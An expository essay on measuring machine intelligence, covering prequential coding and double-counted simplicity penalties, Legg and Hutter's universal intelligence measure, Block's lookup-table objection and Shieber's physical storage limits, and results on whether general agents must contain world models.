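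Suppose the labels are 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, and 900 come up heads. Someone who knows this probability needs 0.15 bits to encode each head and 3.32 bits for each tail, for a total of 469 bits. A learner that doesn't know the probability can estimate it as (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). It needs a full bit for the first flip, because its first estimate is one half, but its estimates then improve. Its total is 474.4 bits, about 5 more than if it had known the probability.

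For the two-part code, Alice might choose the bias from 32 evenly spaced values, which takes 5 bits to specify. The nearest available value is 57/64, or about 0.89. Encoding the flips then takes 469.7 bits, for a total of 474.7 bits.

The two totals are almost equal because the learner's extra 5 bits and Alice's 5-bit message account for the same information. Adding another 5 bits to the learner's total because it ends up storing an estimate of the bias would raise that total to about 479 and count the bias twice. The double-counting argument is therefore correct for information that an agent learns while it is being scored in this way.

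Yang and colleagues call the learner's extra code length its regret, and treat it as the counterpart of the model's length in a two-part code. They note that this needs proof, since the bits Alice sends encode only labels, not the model's parameters. For neural networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, they prove that the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained parameters, measured with a code suited to the networks that training tends to produce. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images, regret had a correlation above 0.9 with how much worse the networks did on new images than on their training images.

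Regret can be larger than the model's description length because a slow learner makes avoidable mistakes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) compares prequential coding with a method in which a changing "teacher" model guides the learner, and predicts that the prequential estimate will be longer. A second penalty for learned parameters would therefore be hardest to justify for slow learners, because their regret may already penalise them by more than their model's description length.

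### Networks that learn from their input

Language models show the same effect without an explicit penalty in their training. Many can learn a new task from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. In *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) point out that the usual training objective, the total error in predicting each next item, is exactly the length of a prequential code. They argue that training a network to reduce this error therefore pushes it to infer both accurate and simple models from its input.

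To test this, they trained two versions of the same network on large numbers of small artificial tasks. The standard version had to predict labels for new inputs. The other had to label inputs already among its examples, so its training rewarded only a good fit to data it had seen. Some tasks used noisy linear functions, some used sums of sine waves, and others were based on the game Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden eight-digit code from guesses and partial feedback.

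With few examples, the standard version predicted new cases better on all three kinds of task, and by a wider margin on the harder ones. With many examples, the two versions did equally well, as the theory predicts, because the length of a model's description matters less as the data grow. Elmoznino and colleagues also had both versions fit curves to noisy points. Given 15 points, the version trained only for fit used high powers of the input to follow the noise, while the standard version found simpler curves closer to the true one.

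*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports a compatible result. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, were trained on tasks of mixed complexity and learned to choose the simplest hypothesis that could explain the examples they were given, even though more flexible hypotheses were available.

These results support the double-counting argument as far as learned models are concerned. But Elmoznino and colleagues also identify a cost that the prediction score leaves out. If D is the data and T is the learning algorithm, they show that

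K(D) ≤ (prequential length of D using T) + K(T).

A complete description of the data has to include the learner, T, because Bob can't decode the data without it. The paper treats K(T) as close to zero when T is a short program such as gradient descent, the standard method for training networks. When T is a trained network with stored weights, K(T) may be large. In the paper, T is trained on many datasets so that it can't succeed by memorising one, which discourages some kinds of complexity but doesn't measure or penalise K(T). Under the paper's inequality, the learner's length should therefore be penalised once, and the prediction errors don't already include that penalty.

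Another of their experiments shows how much the learner's starting point matters. They gave GPT-4, a large OpenAI model from 2023, a description of the Mastermind task and a series of examples. It predicted worse than a much smaller network trained on Mastermind, and even than a baseline that used only the frequency of each label so far. The small network needed less information from the examples because it had already learned how Mastermind works. If a score is based only on prediction errors during the test, the network gets full credit for that knowledge, regardless of where it came from.

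### Knowledge that the agent brings with it

In a follow-up, *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use prequential coding to measure the length of the model that a network learns. They add up how much worse the network predicts during training than after it, and treat the total as the model's length. By this definition, a simple model is one that a network can learn from few examples.

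The experiments used the definition to predict which clues a network would rely on when deciding whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. In one version of the task, the digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue, and its shape was more reliable but took longer to learn. The theory predicts that a network will use colour while examples are scarce, and switch to shape once the better predictions save more bits than the longer model adds. In another version, a network had to memorise many small watermarks to make the most accurate predictions. The theory predicts that it will switch from shape to watermarks later when there are more watermarks to memorise. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

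Networks in these experiments did behave as if each bit of a learned model were penalised, but the size of the penalty depended on the information already in the network at the start. Marty and colleagues add that a pretrained network, which has already learned from a large general collection of data, needs fewer bits to learn a new task because the structure it has already absorbed isn't counted. Yang and colleagues likewise let Alice and Bob share the network's design, its initial weights and the training method before the count begins. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which both sides update exact copies of one model, so the code length leaves out any answers that model already contains.

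The coin example shows how this affects a ranking. Suppose the tester uses the same 1,000 flips every time and compares three agents. One learns the bias during the test, one has the bias built in to 5 bits of precision, and one has a compressed copy of the whole sequence built in.

| Agent | Bits installed before the test | Bits paid during the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the bias | 0 | 474.4 | 474.4 |
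| Has the bias built in | 5 | 469.7 | 474.7 |
| Has every flip built in | about 474 | 0 | about 474 |

(The count of installed bits excludes the ordinary code that each agent needs to run.) Judged only on performance during the test, the agent that memorised the flips is by far the best. Once the installed bits count too, the three are practically equal, as they should be, since the total includes the same information for each agent, whenever the agent acquired it. Here a penalty on stored length doesn't count anything twice. Without it, some or all of the second and third agents' information would go uncounted.

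By hedging, an agent can lose very little if its installed knowledge turns out to be wrong. Suppose it gives the stored sequence an initial probability of one in a thousand and relies on ordinary learning for the rest. It then loses about 0.0014 bits if the stored sequence is wrong, and about 10 bits instead of 474 if it is right. These figures would be the same if the stored sequence were a billion bits long. A performance score penalises an agent for acting on a complicated assumption too early, but not for storing the assumption and waiting for evidence. The same is true of Υ, under which an agent that acts too early loses reward in the simple environments that carry the most weight.

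Some recent measures deliberately leave out installed knowledge. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, score systems that combine language models with tools such as search engines and databases. They count how many bits a receiver with access to the system needs to reconstruct a target, such as a chess move or the answer to a question. The size of the model and its tools does not count. In all five experiments, adding components reduced the number of bits needed. This is a sensible way to find out what a component contributes, but it would be a poor way to tell understanding from storage, because a system with every target in its database would need only enough bits to identify the right one. Some compression contests avoid this problem by also counting the size of the decompression program.

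### General predictors cannot be short

Legg proved in a 2006 paper that the most capable programs for predicting sequences of bits are not always short. That result counts against a critic who accepts all of the above but thinks a length penalty is unnecessary because the most capable agents will have short programs anyway.

In the proof, a predictor is a program that always gives a definite guess for the next bit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and it may use unlimited time, memory and data. The theorem is that any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n, minus a constant that doesn't depend on n.

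The proof builds a sequence that a given predictor p always gets wrong. Each bit is the opposite of what p predicts after seeing the earlier bits. A program for this sequence needs only a copy of p and a few instructions for flipping its predictions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must be more complex than n, so p's complexity can't be far below n.

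Legg also shows that a predictor of about n bits is enough. It stores the number of programs, among those of n bits or fewer, that generate infinite sequences. It runs all the programs in parallel, waits until that many have produced enough output, and predicts from the first whose output matches the data so far. For n = 1,000, the stored number takes at most about 1,021 bits. The shortest predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 bits is therefore about 1,000 bits long, give or take a few dozen bits and a constant.

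In his thesis, Legg argues that the limit also applies to agents that act, since prediction is central to what they do. A computable agent that can learn a wider range of environments eventually needs a longer program, even if no shorter one would do. Compactness and breadth of ability are therefore different qualities, and a measure that rewards one may not reward the other. The theorem also partly supports critics of the penalty, because penalising length will sometimes mean penalising generality.

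It is unclear how often that happens. The theorem is about eventual success on every sequence up to some complexity, while Υ depends mostly on simple environments, so the last few bits of generality may add almost nothing to an agent's score. A result in Legg's thesis also limits the theorem's practical importance. A single predictor of fixed length can learn every sequence that some program computes reasonably quickly, meaning that, after some point, the program reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits seen so far. The same method works with any other computable limit in place of 2^n. Therefore, only sequences that nobody could compute in practice force a predictor to be long.

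A short and very general predictor exists for sequences that people could compute, but it is useless. After only 50 bits it might need 5 × 10^30 steps to make its next guess, and it could make a great many mistakes before settling on the right program. Practical systems are long partly because they store knowledge, which saves computing time and prevents mistakes that they would otherwise have to learn from. A penalty based only on length ignores the saved time, and could rank the useless predictor above a practical one unless the practical one's better performance outweighs its larger penalty.

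The argument that simplicity is "already counted" therefore holds for what an agent learns during a test that scores it from its first mistake, but not for what the agent had stored beforehand. A designer can avoid double counting by measuring the program's length when the test begins and ignoring what it stores later. If a test of a language model begins before training, the errors the model makes while acquiring its knowledge already lower its score, so the length penalty should cover only the untrained network and the training program. If the test begins after training, the same knowledge is part of the program, and no other part of the score penalises it.

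## The lookup-table objection and the demand for compression

Penalising what an agent has stored before a test doesn't count anything twice, but a designer still needs a reason to do so. The usual reason comes from a thought experiment about a machine with every answer stored in advance.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds sensible conversations entirely by looking up stored replies. He was arguing against a view inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On the strongest version of this view that Block could construct, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

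Suppose the test lasts an hour. A person can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A team of programmers lists every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. To keep the personality consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one, and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds those that begin with A, B, C and types the next sentence from one of them. This continues until the hour ends. In a more compact version, the programmers store a branching tree, with one reply to each remark the judge might make at each point.

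The machine replies sensibly whatever the judge types, so it counts as intelligent on the view that Block opposes. He thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of everything it says, including any clever puns. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He claims only that at least one way of producing behaviour is not intelligent, so he would accept Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours.

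Block extends the argument beyond conversation by imagining Martian eyes that send the brain a grid of black and white dots. Only finitely many such grids are possible, so only finitely many sequences of them can occur in a given time. Programmers could in principle store a response to each sequence, and a robot with this table would act as a person would in every situation. Leike and Hutter's table of AIXI's first k actions is built in the same way. Any score based only on behaviour must give a table the same result as the agent it copies, so the objection applies to Υ as well as to the Turing test. Legg and Hutter admit this and call the possibility of such a machine worrisome.

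Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, and he sets aside the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Υ measures degrees of intelligence, so his objection needs adapting. The adapted objection would be that a machine with no thought of its own could score higher on Υ than people who think.

### How large the table would be

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates the size of a lookup table for short conversations. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible conversations of 100 words, and each needs its own entry. If a stored response is also 100 words long, it takes about 1,300 bits, and the whole table takes about 10^403 bits. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so even if every atom could hold a complete entry, the table would need 10^320 universes.

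The table for the coin game grew threefold with each round, whereas this one grows 10,000-fold with each word. In the tree version, only the judge's words multiply the entries, because the programmers need just one reply to each remark. If the judge typed half of the 100 words, about 10^200 entries would be enough.

Most strings of 100 words are gibberish, so Choi's figure is too high if the judge always makes sense. Block considers an estimate that excludes gibberish. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues had estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences, and Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them are meaningful. An hour's test might use 100 such sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations. At that rate there would be only 10^75 conversations of 100 words but 10^400 by about 530 words, so excluding gibberish delays the combinatorial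 explosion by a few minutes of talk.

Block is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a definition has to be correct for every logically possible machine. His argument therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone could build the lookup-table machine.

### Asking for a compressed representation

A designer who agrees with Block can add a condition on the agent's internal workings. Dowe and Hajek (1997) proposed one in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, and they called the extension "non-behavioural" in the title of their 1998 version. As Legg and Hutter describe the condition, the agent must have a compressed representation of the subject it is tested on, which rules out lookup tables. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) takes the condition to mean that the program must be of reasonable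 size.

Requiring compression would separate a multiplication table from a program that calculates the products. A table of the products of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries of up to 20 bits each, or 2.5 megabytes. A program for long multiplication gives the same answers and might take a few hundred bytes. The program can be so short because it contains the rule that the products follow, whereas the table would be just as long if its entries were random.

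Compression is therefore evidence that an agent, or whoever built it, has found a pattern. Dowe later explained the purpose of the proposal with José Hernández-Orallo in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), where they say that the ability to infer patterns from examples is necessary for intelligence, though possibly "not sufficient". The proposal was also a reply to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. *Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests*, by Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, adds that the test would force its subject to learn, and that two-part compression expresses this ability mathematically. The multiplication table saves nothing as the model in a two-part code, because it is as long as the list of answers it is supposed to shorten.

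These accounts leave open whether a tester would set problems about patterns or inspect the program. Setting problems keeps the test behavioural, and a large enough table could contain those answers too. Only inspection is certain to exclude the table, and the tester would have to check the table's stored length, because its policy is as compressible as the multiplication program's.

Checking a program's length wouldn't catch every agent that borrows its intelligence. Block describes a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other, so that the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Block uses the story to show that performance can merely echo someone else's intelligence. But Jones's method can be stated in a sentence, so a program that used it would receive almost no length penalty. Requiring compression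 excludes an agent that stores other people's answers, but a tester has to isolate the agent to stop it from passing them on live. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues themselves warn against defining intelligence as the ability to compress.

### Why Legg and Hutter leave the table alone

Legg and Hutter reply to Block that they "simply do not care" whether a successful agent is a gigantic table. Their theoretical reason is that a definition can be simpler and more general if it ignores what happens inside the agent. They also want to build powerful machines, and for that practical purpose what matters is how well a machine works. They give Searle much the same answer. If understanding improves an agent's performance in some well-defined situation, Υ already measures it in part, and if it makes no measurable difference, they see no practical reason to care about it.

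Legg and Hutter's reply is stronger for Υ than for an ordinary test. People usually distrust memorised answers because such answers fail when the questions change. But Υ covers every environment within its limits, so a table can score close to the maximum only if it also has good responses to the changed questions. The reply doesn't protect a test that samples a few hundred environments, because a table with the answers to just those few hundred could get full marks and still have a very low Υ.

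It also doesn't refute Block's claim that the table has no thought of its own. They answer that the table would be extraordinarily capable, which could be true even if Block is right.

### Whether a table could pass a real test

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber takes a position between these two in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He grants that Block's machine is logically possible, so passing a Turing test doesn't strictly prove intelligence. But he argues that if physical storage has any limit, a judge can be almost certain that a machine that passes is not a lookup table. He proposes a sufficient condition for intelligence, not a definition: an agent is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

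His model is the interactive proof, a method from computer science in which a questioner gains confidence in a claim by setting random challenges. Suppose someone claims that two large networks of points and lines have different structures. The questioner secretly picks one, scrambles its points, and asks which network it was. If the structures are the same, the other person can only guess, and would guess correctly twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts.

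Shieber applies similar reasoning to conversation. He says an agent has a general capacity to converse if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. The judge tries k sequences chosen at random and passes the agent if it replies sensibly to more than three quarters of them. An agent without the capacity passes with probability less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. Although a small table could hold the answers to the sequences the judge happens to try, a table that covers half of all possible sequences is about as impossible as one that covers them all.

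The questions must be chosen at random, because if the machine's builders know them in advance, they can store the answers in very little space. Shieber compares this to a rigged product demonstration, which convinces an onlooker but not someone who knows how the questions were picked.

He then sets a limit on storage. At scales below about 10^(−35) metres, he argues, trying to store a bit would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. One bit in each cube of that width gives 10^105 bits per cubic metre. Taking the universe to be 15 billion years old, he calculates that at most 10^79 cubic metres of it could affect any given place. The product is 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200 to be safe.

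A table of 10^200 bits can distinguish conversations that contain at most about 670 bits of information. English carries about 5 bits per word because much of it is predictable, so the limit is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. It would be about 50 words at Choi's 13 bits per word and about 270 at the rate implied by Block's estimate, so it lies somewhere between 15 and 80 seconds of speech. Even if the universe could store 10^1200 bits, Shieber's limit would rise only to about 800 words.

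Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, tightened the result by accounting for the speed of light. His updated figure for a store as large as the universe was 36.6 seconds, but most of that store would be too far away to affect a reply in time. Counting only what a signal could reach during the conversation cuts the limit to about 27 seconds, regardless of the age of the universe. If storage capacity depends on surface area rather than volume, as work on quantum gravity suggests, the limit is about 18 seconds. For a store with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre, it is less than 6 seconds. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber remarks that a test lasting a few seconds is not a Turing test.

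This is a good reason not to worry about exhaustive tables for conversation. It gives numerical support to Legg and Hutter's view that resource limits are unnecessary in a definition if nature already imposes them. But the result depends on how many things a judge can say. Leike and Hutter's 100-step table, which scores almost as high as AIXI, needs only about 10^30 entries if the agent receives one of two signals at each step. At one bit per entry and a terabit per cubic centimetre, it would fill a cube more than 10 kilometres on each side. A table that size is impractical to build, but it is far below Shieber's limits.

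The physical impossibility of building the lookup table also matters less for a definition of intelligence than for a test. The agent with the highest Υ is AIXI, which no machine can run. Since Legg and Hutter accept an impossible agent at the top of their scale, they can't dismiss the table merely because it is impossible to build.

Block had anticipated a ban on exponential growth and thought it would fail. If the ban covers methods whose demands would eventually grow exponentially, it may exclude people, because our own thinking may succeed only by delaying that growth. But a ban that allows delay might admit a cleverly reduced table. Block also described a compact computer that he thought was arguably unintelligent. It predicts a person's behaviour by calculating the movement of every particle in the person's body, and it could run for a decade without growing because it would only be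 solving the same equations again. Many people would say that this machine thinks. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that a similar claim, about a machine that simulates a person's psychology, had gone too far.

### Who filled in the table

McDermott examines what the table would have to contain and how it could have come to exist. Each stored reply would need a schedule for typing its characters, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and the judge would notice if the timing were wrong. To keep the table small, McDermott limits each of the judge's remarks to 85 words, nearly all from a list of 10,000, with a little room for invented words and punctuation. That still allows about 10^367 different remarks per turn. He estimates that an hour with 50 exchanges would require about 10^17,500 entries, although multiplying his figures gives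 a number closer to 10^18,350.

Block had suggested that a modest number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks might do as well as most people. McDermott objects that the tricks would change what kind of machine it is. If a judge says that his name is Pradeep and later asks the machine to recall it, a pure table needs a separate branch for every name he might have given. A program can instead save the name in a labelled slot and use one branch for all names. Each such trick replaces stored answers with computation, and finding enough of them to sustain an hour's conversation is a research problem in AI. A designer who wants to penalise memorisation therefore faces programs that rely on stored answers to different degrees, with no clear boundary between tables and algorithms.

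The table's origin matters because Block gives the programmers the credit for its replies. McDermott starts with an actor who takes the test live, pretending to be Aunt Bertha, which everyone would call cheating. He then imagines a vast crowd of actors who each record a reply to one possible next remark, and the judge hears the recording that fits. The judge is still talking to actors, only with a short delay. The crowd could work two remarks ahead, then three, and eventually record the whole hour in advance. McDermott sees no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to the actors. He concludes that a table made by actors only transmits their thoughts, and he rules it out for that reason.

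McDermott thinks a computer could produce the table instead. Suppose psychologists had a program that modelled a person's mind, apart from what experience feels like. A computcould run the model on every possible conversation and store the results. Programmers do the same on a small scale when they replace a slow calculation with stored results. McDermott regards the finished table as an optimised version of the model, "with the same intelligence, just a shorter lifespan", since it runs out after an hour. In his view, anyone who would call the model intelligent should say the same of the table.

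His treatment of the actors suggests a reply. If a table made by actors records their thinking, then a table made by running a model seems to record the model's thinking. Block could accept that the model was intelligent while it ran but deny that any intelligence remains when a machine plays back the results. McDermott would then have to explain why an optimised program keeps its intelligence when a recording does not. The reply does not refute his more modest official conclusion that nobody has shown that the table must be unintelligent.

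A penalty on the Kolmogorov complexity of the table's policy also depends on how the table was made. If a model generated the table, the penalty would be at most roughly the penalty for the model's own length, because the model and a few instructions for running it describe the table completely. If the actors improvised freely, the penalty could be almost as large as one on the table's stored length.

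### Whether the table is useful and whether it is intelligent

Legg and Hutter measure what an agent can achieve, whereas Block asks whether it thinks. Someone who had Block's table for all of life's situations could use it to run a company or treat patients, with results as good as those of the person it copied. Whether anything in the table counts as thought would make no difference to the company or the patients, but it might matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to praise the machine or its programmers.

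A measure built from rewards necessarily assesses usefulness, because rewards record what an agent achieves. Subtracting a penalty per bit wouldn't resolve Block's question. The penalty would lower the table's score to far below zero but barely change the score of Jones's method. It could also rank an agent that reasons with a long program below one that always presses the same button. If McDermott is right, it would also lower an intelligent system's score because the system is large.

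Answering Block's question might not require looking inside the machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to him, argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes. If so, the remedy is a better test of behaviour.

A designer can still have a practical reason to care about stored answers, because they may fail on tasks that the test left out. This concern about usefulness applies to tests that sample a limited number of tasks, but not to Υ itself, which includes every task within its limits.

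## When good performance alone rules out a lookup table

Whether a high score can rule out a lookup table depends on how the measure combines results from different tasks. Under Υ, a finite table can come arbitrarily close to any agent's score. If the measure instead requires success on an infinite family of tasks, no finite table can satisfy it.

### A table that copies any agent

For any agent and any margin ε, such as 0.01, there is a finite lookup table whose Υ falls short of the agent's by less than ε. We can prove this by discarding most of the environments and then ignoring the distant future.

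The weights 2^(−K(μ)) add up to at most 1, so a finite number of environments carry all but ε/2 of the total weight, as Hibbard observed. No agent can earn more than 1 in any environment. The table therefore loses a total of at most ε/2 in the remaining environments, whatever it does in them.

In each of the remaining environments, the agent's expected reward over all time is also at most 1, so the reward it can expect after step k shrinks towards zero as k grows. Choose k large enough that less than ε/2 remains in every one of them, which is possible because there are only finitely many. Now build a table that copies the agent's action for every history of up to k steps and repeats one arbitrary action after that. Up to step k it earns exactly what the agent earns. After step k it loses less than ε/2 in each environment, and since the weights add up to at most 1, it loses less than ε/2 overall.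 The two losses together come to less than ε. The table may even outscore the agent, if the arbitrary action happens to earn rewards that the agent would have missed. (If the agent chooses its actions at random, the table can store the probabilities, rounded finely enough to make no real difference.)

The proof is shorter for the discounted version that Leike and Hutter use. Discounting limits the loss after step k by the same amount in every environment, so the proof doesn't need to discard any. With a discount factor of 0.95, the limit is 0.95^k, or about 0.077 after 50 steps. If the agent has a fixed lifetime of k steps, the table loses nothing.

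Without discounting, k can be enormous. A short program can describe an environment that gives no reward until step 10^100 and then rewards the agent for repeating the signal it has just received. To do well there, a lookup table must cover 10^100 steps.

A lookup table is huge even for a modest horizon. Suppose the agent receives one of four possible percepts (an observation together with its reward) at each step. There are then 4^50, or about 1.3 × 10^30, different histories of 50 steps, and each needs its own entry. Including shorter histories brings the total to about 1.7 × 10^30. With a discount factor of 0.95, halving the possible loss takes 14 more steps, which makes the table about 270 million times as large.

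For any passing mark on Υ below the maximum, some lookup table will pass. Leike and Hutter note that no computable policy reaches the maximum when the agent has no fixed lifetime, so requiring a perfect score would then exclude every table but also every other program. In practice, a high score may still be good evidence against a table, but only because storage is limited, as in Shieber's argument about conversation.

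### When the questions never run out

Choi considers a case in which no finite table is enough. In Searle's Chinese room, a rulebook has to produce the answers of a fluent Chinese speaker, who could answer "What is four times thirty-seven?" Every pair of whole numbers gives another such question, so a table would need infinitely many entries, and a physical book can't hold them. Choi concludes that any finite rulebook that passes the test must use an algorithm for arithmetic. It might multiply by repeated addition, with further rules for carrying digits and converting Chinese numerals.

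The proof is valid if the judge may ask about numbers of any length, but a time limit restricts their length. A judge who types five digits a second for an hour can enter 18,000 digits, which allows roughly 10^18,000 different questions, an enormous but finite number. Choi concedes that the proof doesn't appear to rule out Block's machine when the domain is bounded, and argues from the size of the table instead. People wouldn't meet the unbounded requirement either. Long multiplication works for numbers of any length, but nobody can use it on two numbers that take longer than a lifetime to read.

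The proposition also allows tables inside an algorithm, since it rules out only a rulebook that consists entirely of a table. Long multiplication, for example, uses a table of the 100 products of single digits, and the rules for carrying extend it to numbers of any length.

Some systems that are not tables fail too. One of Choi's examples is a circuit that adds two numbers of up to n bits. Doubling n about doubles the number of logic gates the circuit needs, but it squares the number of entries a table needs. The circuit therefore grows far more slowly than the table, but it still can't add numbers longer than n bits.

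### From behaving like an agent to being built like one

Even when we can rule out a lookup table, we learn little about what the agent contains instead. The agent structure problem is whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. *Agent structure problem*, a short history of the question, traces its recent form to a 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, and calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". Nobody can prove it yet because "agent-like" behaviour and structure have no settled definitions.

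Garrabrant did not think a giant lookup table refuted the idea. Perhaps the only way to produce a table that behaves like an agent is to have an agent search for its entries. He therefore allowed the agent-like structure to be in the program, the history that produced it, or the process that drew someone's attention to it. McDermott's question about who filled in Block's table raises the same possibility.

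Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, wants a stronger result. He wants to show that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states, it very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. By a search process, he means a largely separate part that takes in a problem and returns a plan. Proving that the system behaves as if it had these parts would not be enough, since a lookup table could behave that way too.

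One reader's comment on Wentworth's post describes an agent that samples many candidate models of the world and adjusts its plan slightly for each one, according to how well that candidate fits the evidence. In the long run it should reach the same plan as an agent that builds its model first. It would be hard to classify because its behaviour depends on modelling the world, but it never stores an overall model that someone could find in its memory.

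Alex Altair, who has tried to state the problem formally, excludes tables by limiting the length of the program. A table soon exceeds any such limit, but a shorter program with the same behaviour can stay under it, and whatever makes the shorter version possible is the structure Altair wants to study. The limit must be loose enough to allow at least one real agent, because no ten-line program performs well at everything. Altair hopes for a theorem that gives a lower bound on a program's agent structure, based on its length, its running time and its shortfall from ideal performance.

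In the earlier example, with four percepts and two actions, a limit of 10^15 bits leaves room for a table that covers 24 steps. At a discount factor of 0.95, that table can score as much as 0.29 lower than the agent it copies, while an algorithm that fits under the limit can keep performing well after step 24. Requiring a high score within a length limit can therefore exclude tables when requiring a high score alone cannot.

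### Environments that keep growing

Altair's other suggestion is to require robustness. Any finite table will lack rows it needs in some larger set of environments, but an agent that has found a general rule may still succeed there. Researchers who built on this work have proved a theorem that makes the idea precise.

They consider a sequence of finite environments, each containing all the states and transitions of the one before. Each environment has a finite set of goals, which includes all the goals of the smaller environments. An agent's performance in an environment is the sum of its chances of success over every combination of starting state and goal. This sum never falls as the environment grows, and the agent's robustness is the rate at which it rises. For the least robust agents, the sum eventually stops rising. For the most robust, it rises as quickly as the number of combinations.

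In this setting, a lookup table is a finite list of inputs with an action for each, plus one default action for every input that is not on the list. An input contains the goal, the starting state and everything that has happened since. A finite list can mention only finitely many combinations of starting state and goal. For any other combination, the agent takes its default action from beginning to end. Therefore

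performance of the table ≤ c + performance of an agent that always takes the default action,

where c is the number of combinations on the list. However long the list is, it adds a fixed amount, so in the long run the table's performance grows no faster than that of an agent that always presses the same button.

Suppose an environment of size n has n tasks. Half require going left and half require going right, and a sign shows which. One agent always goes left, another has a table with the answers to 1,000 tasks (500 of each kind) and otherwise goes left, and a third reads the sign.

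| Tasks | Always goes left | Table of 1,000 answers | Reads the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,500 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,500 | 1,000,000 |

The table's lead over the agent that always goes left stays at 500, while the sign reader's lead grows without limit, which proves that the sign reader is not a table. The inequality above separates the three agents even though they are equally robust by the theorem's own definition. That definition compares growth rates in big-O notation, which ignores constant factors, and all three agents' totals grow in proportion to n.

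The theorem's conclusion about structure also assumes that the agent is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. Each symbol moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, and the state it ends in determines its action. An agent that is more robust than every one-button agent must use at least two actions for infinitely many inputs each, since otherwise a finite list of exceptions and a default action would describe it. Some of those inputs are longer than the number of states, so the automaton must return to a state it has already been in, and so go round a loop.

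A lookup table can also have a loop. Its diagram can be drawn as a tree that leads each listed input to its own state and sends every other input to a default state, which the automaton never leaves. A more robust agent must also have a second inescapable state with a different action, a loop it can leave, or a loop that runs through several states.

"Structured" means only that the automaton has such loops. A two-state automaton that takes one action when its input ends in 0 and another when it ends in 1 qualifies, even though it doesn't model the world or plan. The researchers acknowledge that this is far from what they would call an agent. The assumption also excludes some useful programs, such as one that multiplies numbers of any length, because this takes working memory that grows with the numbers and a finite automaton's memory is fixed. The inequality still applies to such programs,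 because it depends only on behaviour.

Robustness doesn't limit how much an agent stores. An agent that looked up a trillion tasks in a table and read the sign for the rest would be as robust as one that only reads the sign. Requiring robustness excludes an agent that has only a table, but a designer who objects to the trillion stored answers still needs a penalty or a limit on size.

### What general agents must contain

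Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, every state can be reached from every other, and the rules never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and n is its depth. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the largest fraction by which the agent may fall short.

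The proof shows how to extract the model by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose a door opens with probability P each time the agent pushes it, and a researcher wants to find P without touching the door. The researcher asks the agent to take either action L or action R, then push the door 100 times. If the agent took L, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it took R, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A capable agent chooses whichever action is more likely to succeed. If P is 0.3, that is R for every k up to 29 and L from 30 onwards, so the researcher can infer P from the value of k at which the agent switches. Repeating this for every action in every state produces the whole model.

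An agent may choose wrongly near the switching point, so the estimate has an error. Richens and colleagues prove that it is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.07 when the depth is 101 and about 0.007 when it is 10,001. Agents that succeed at longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models. But an agent can be optimal for goals that concern only the next step without containing any information about these probabilities.

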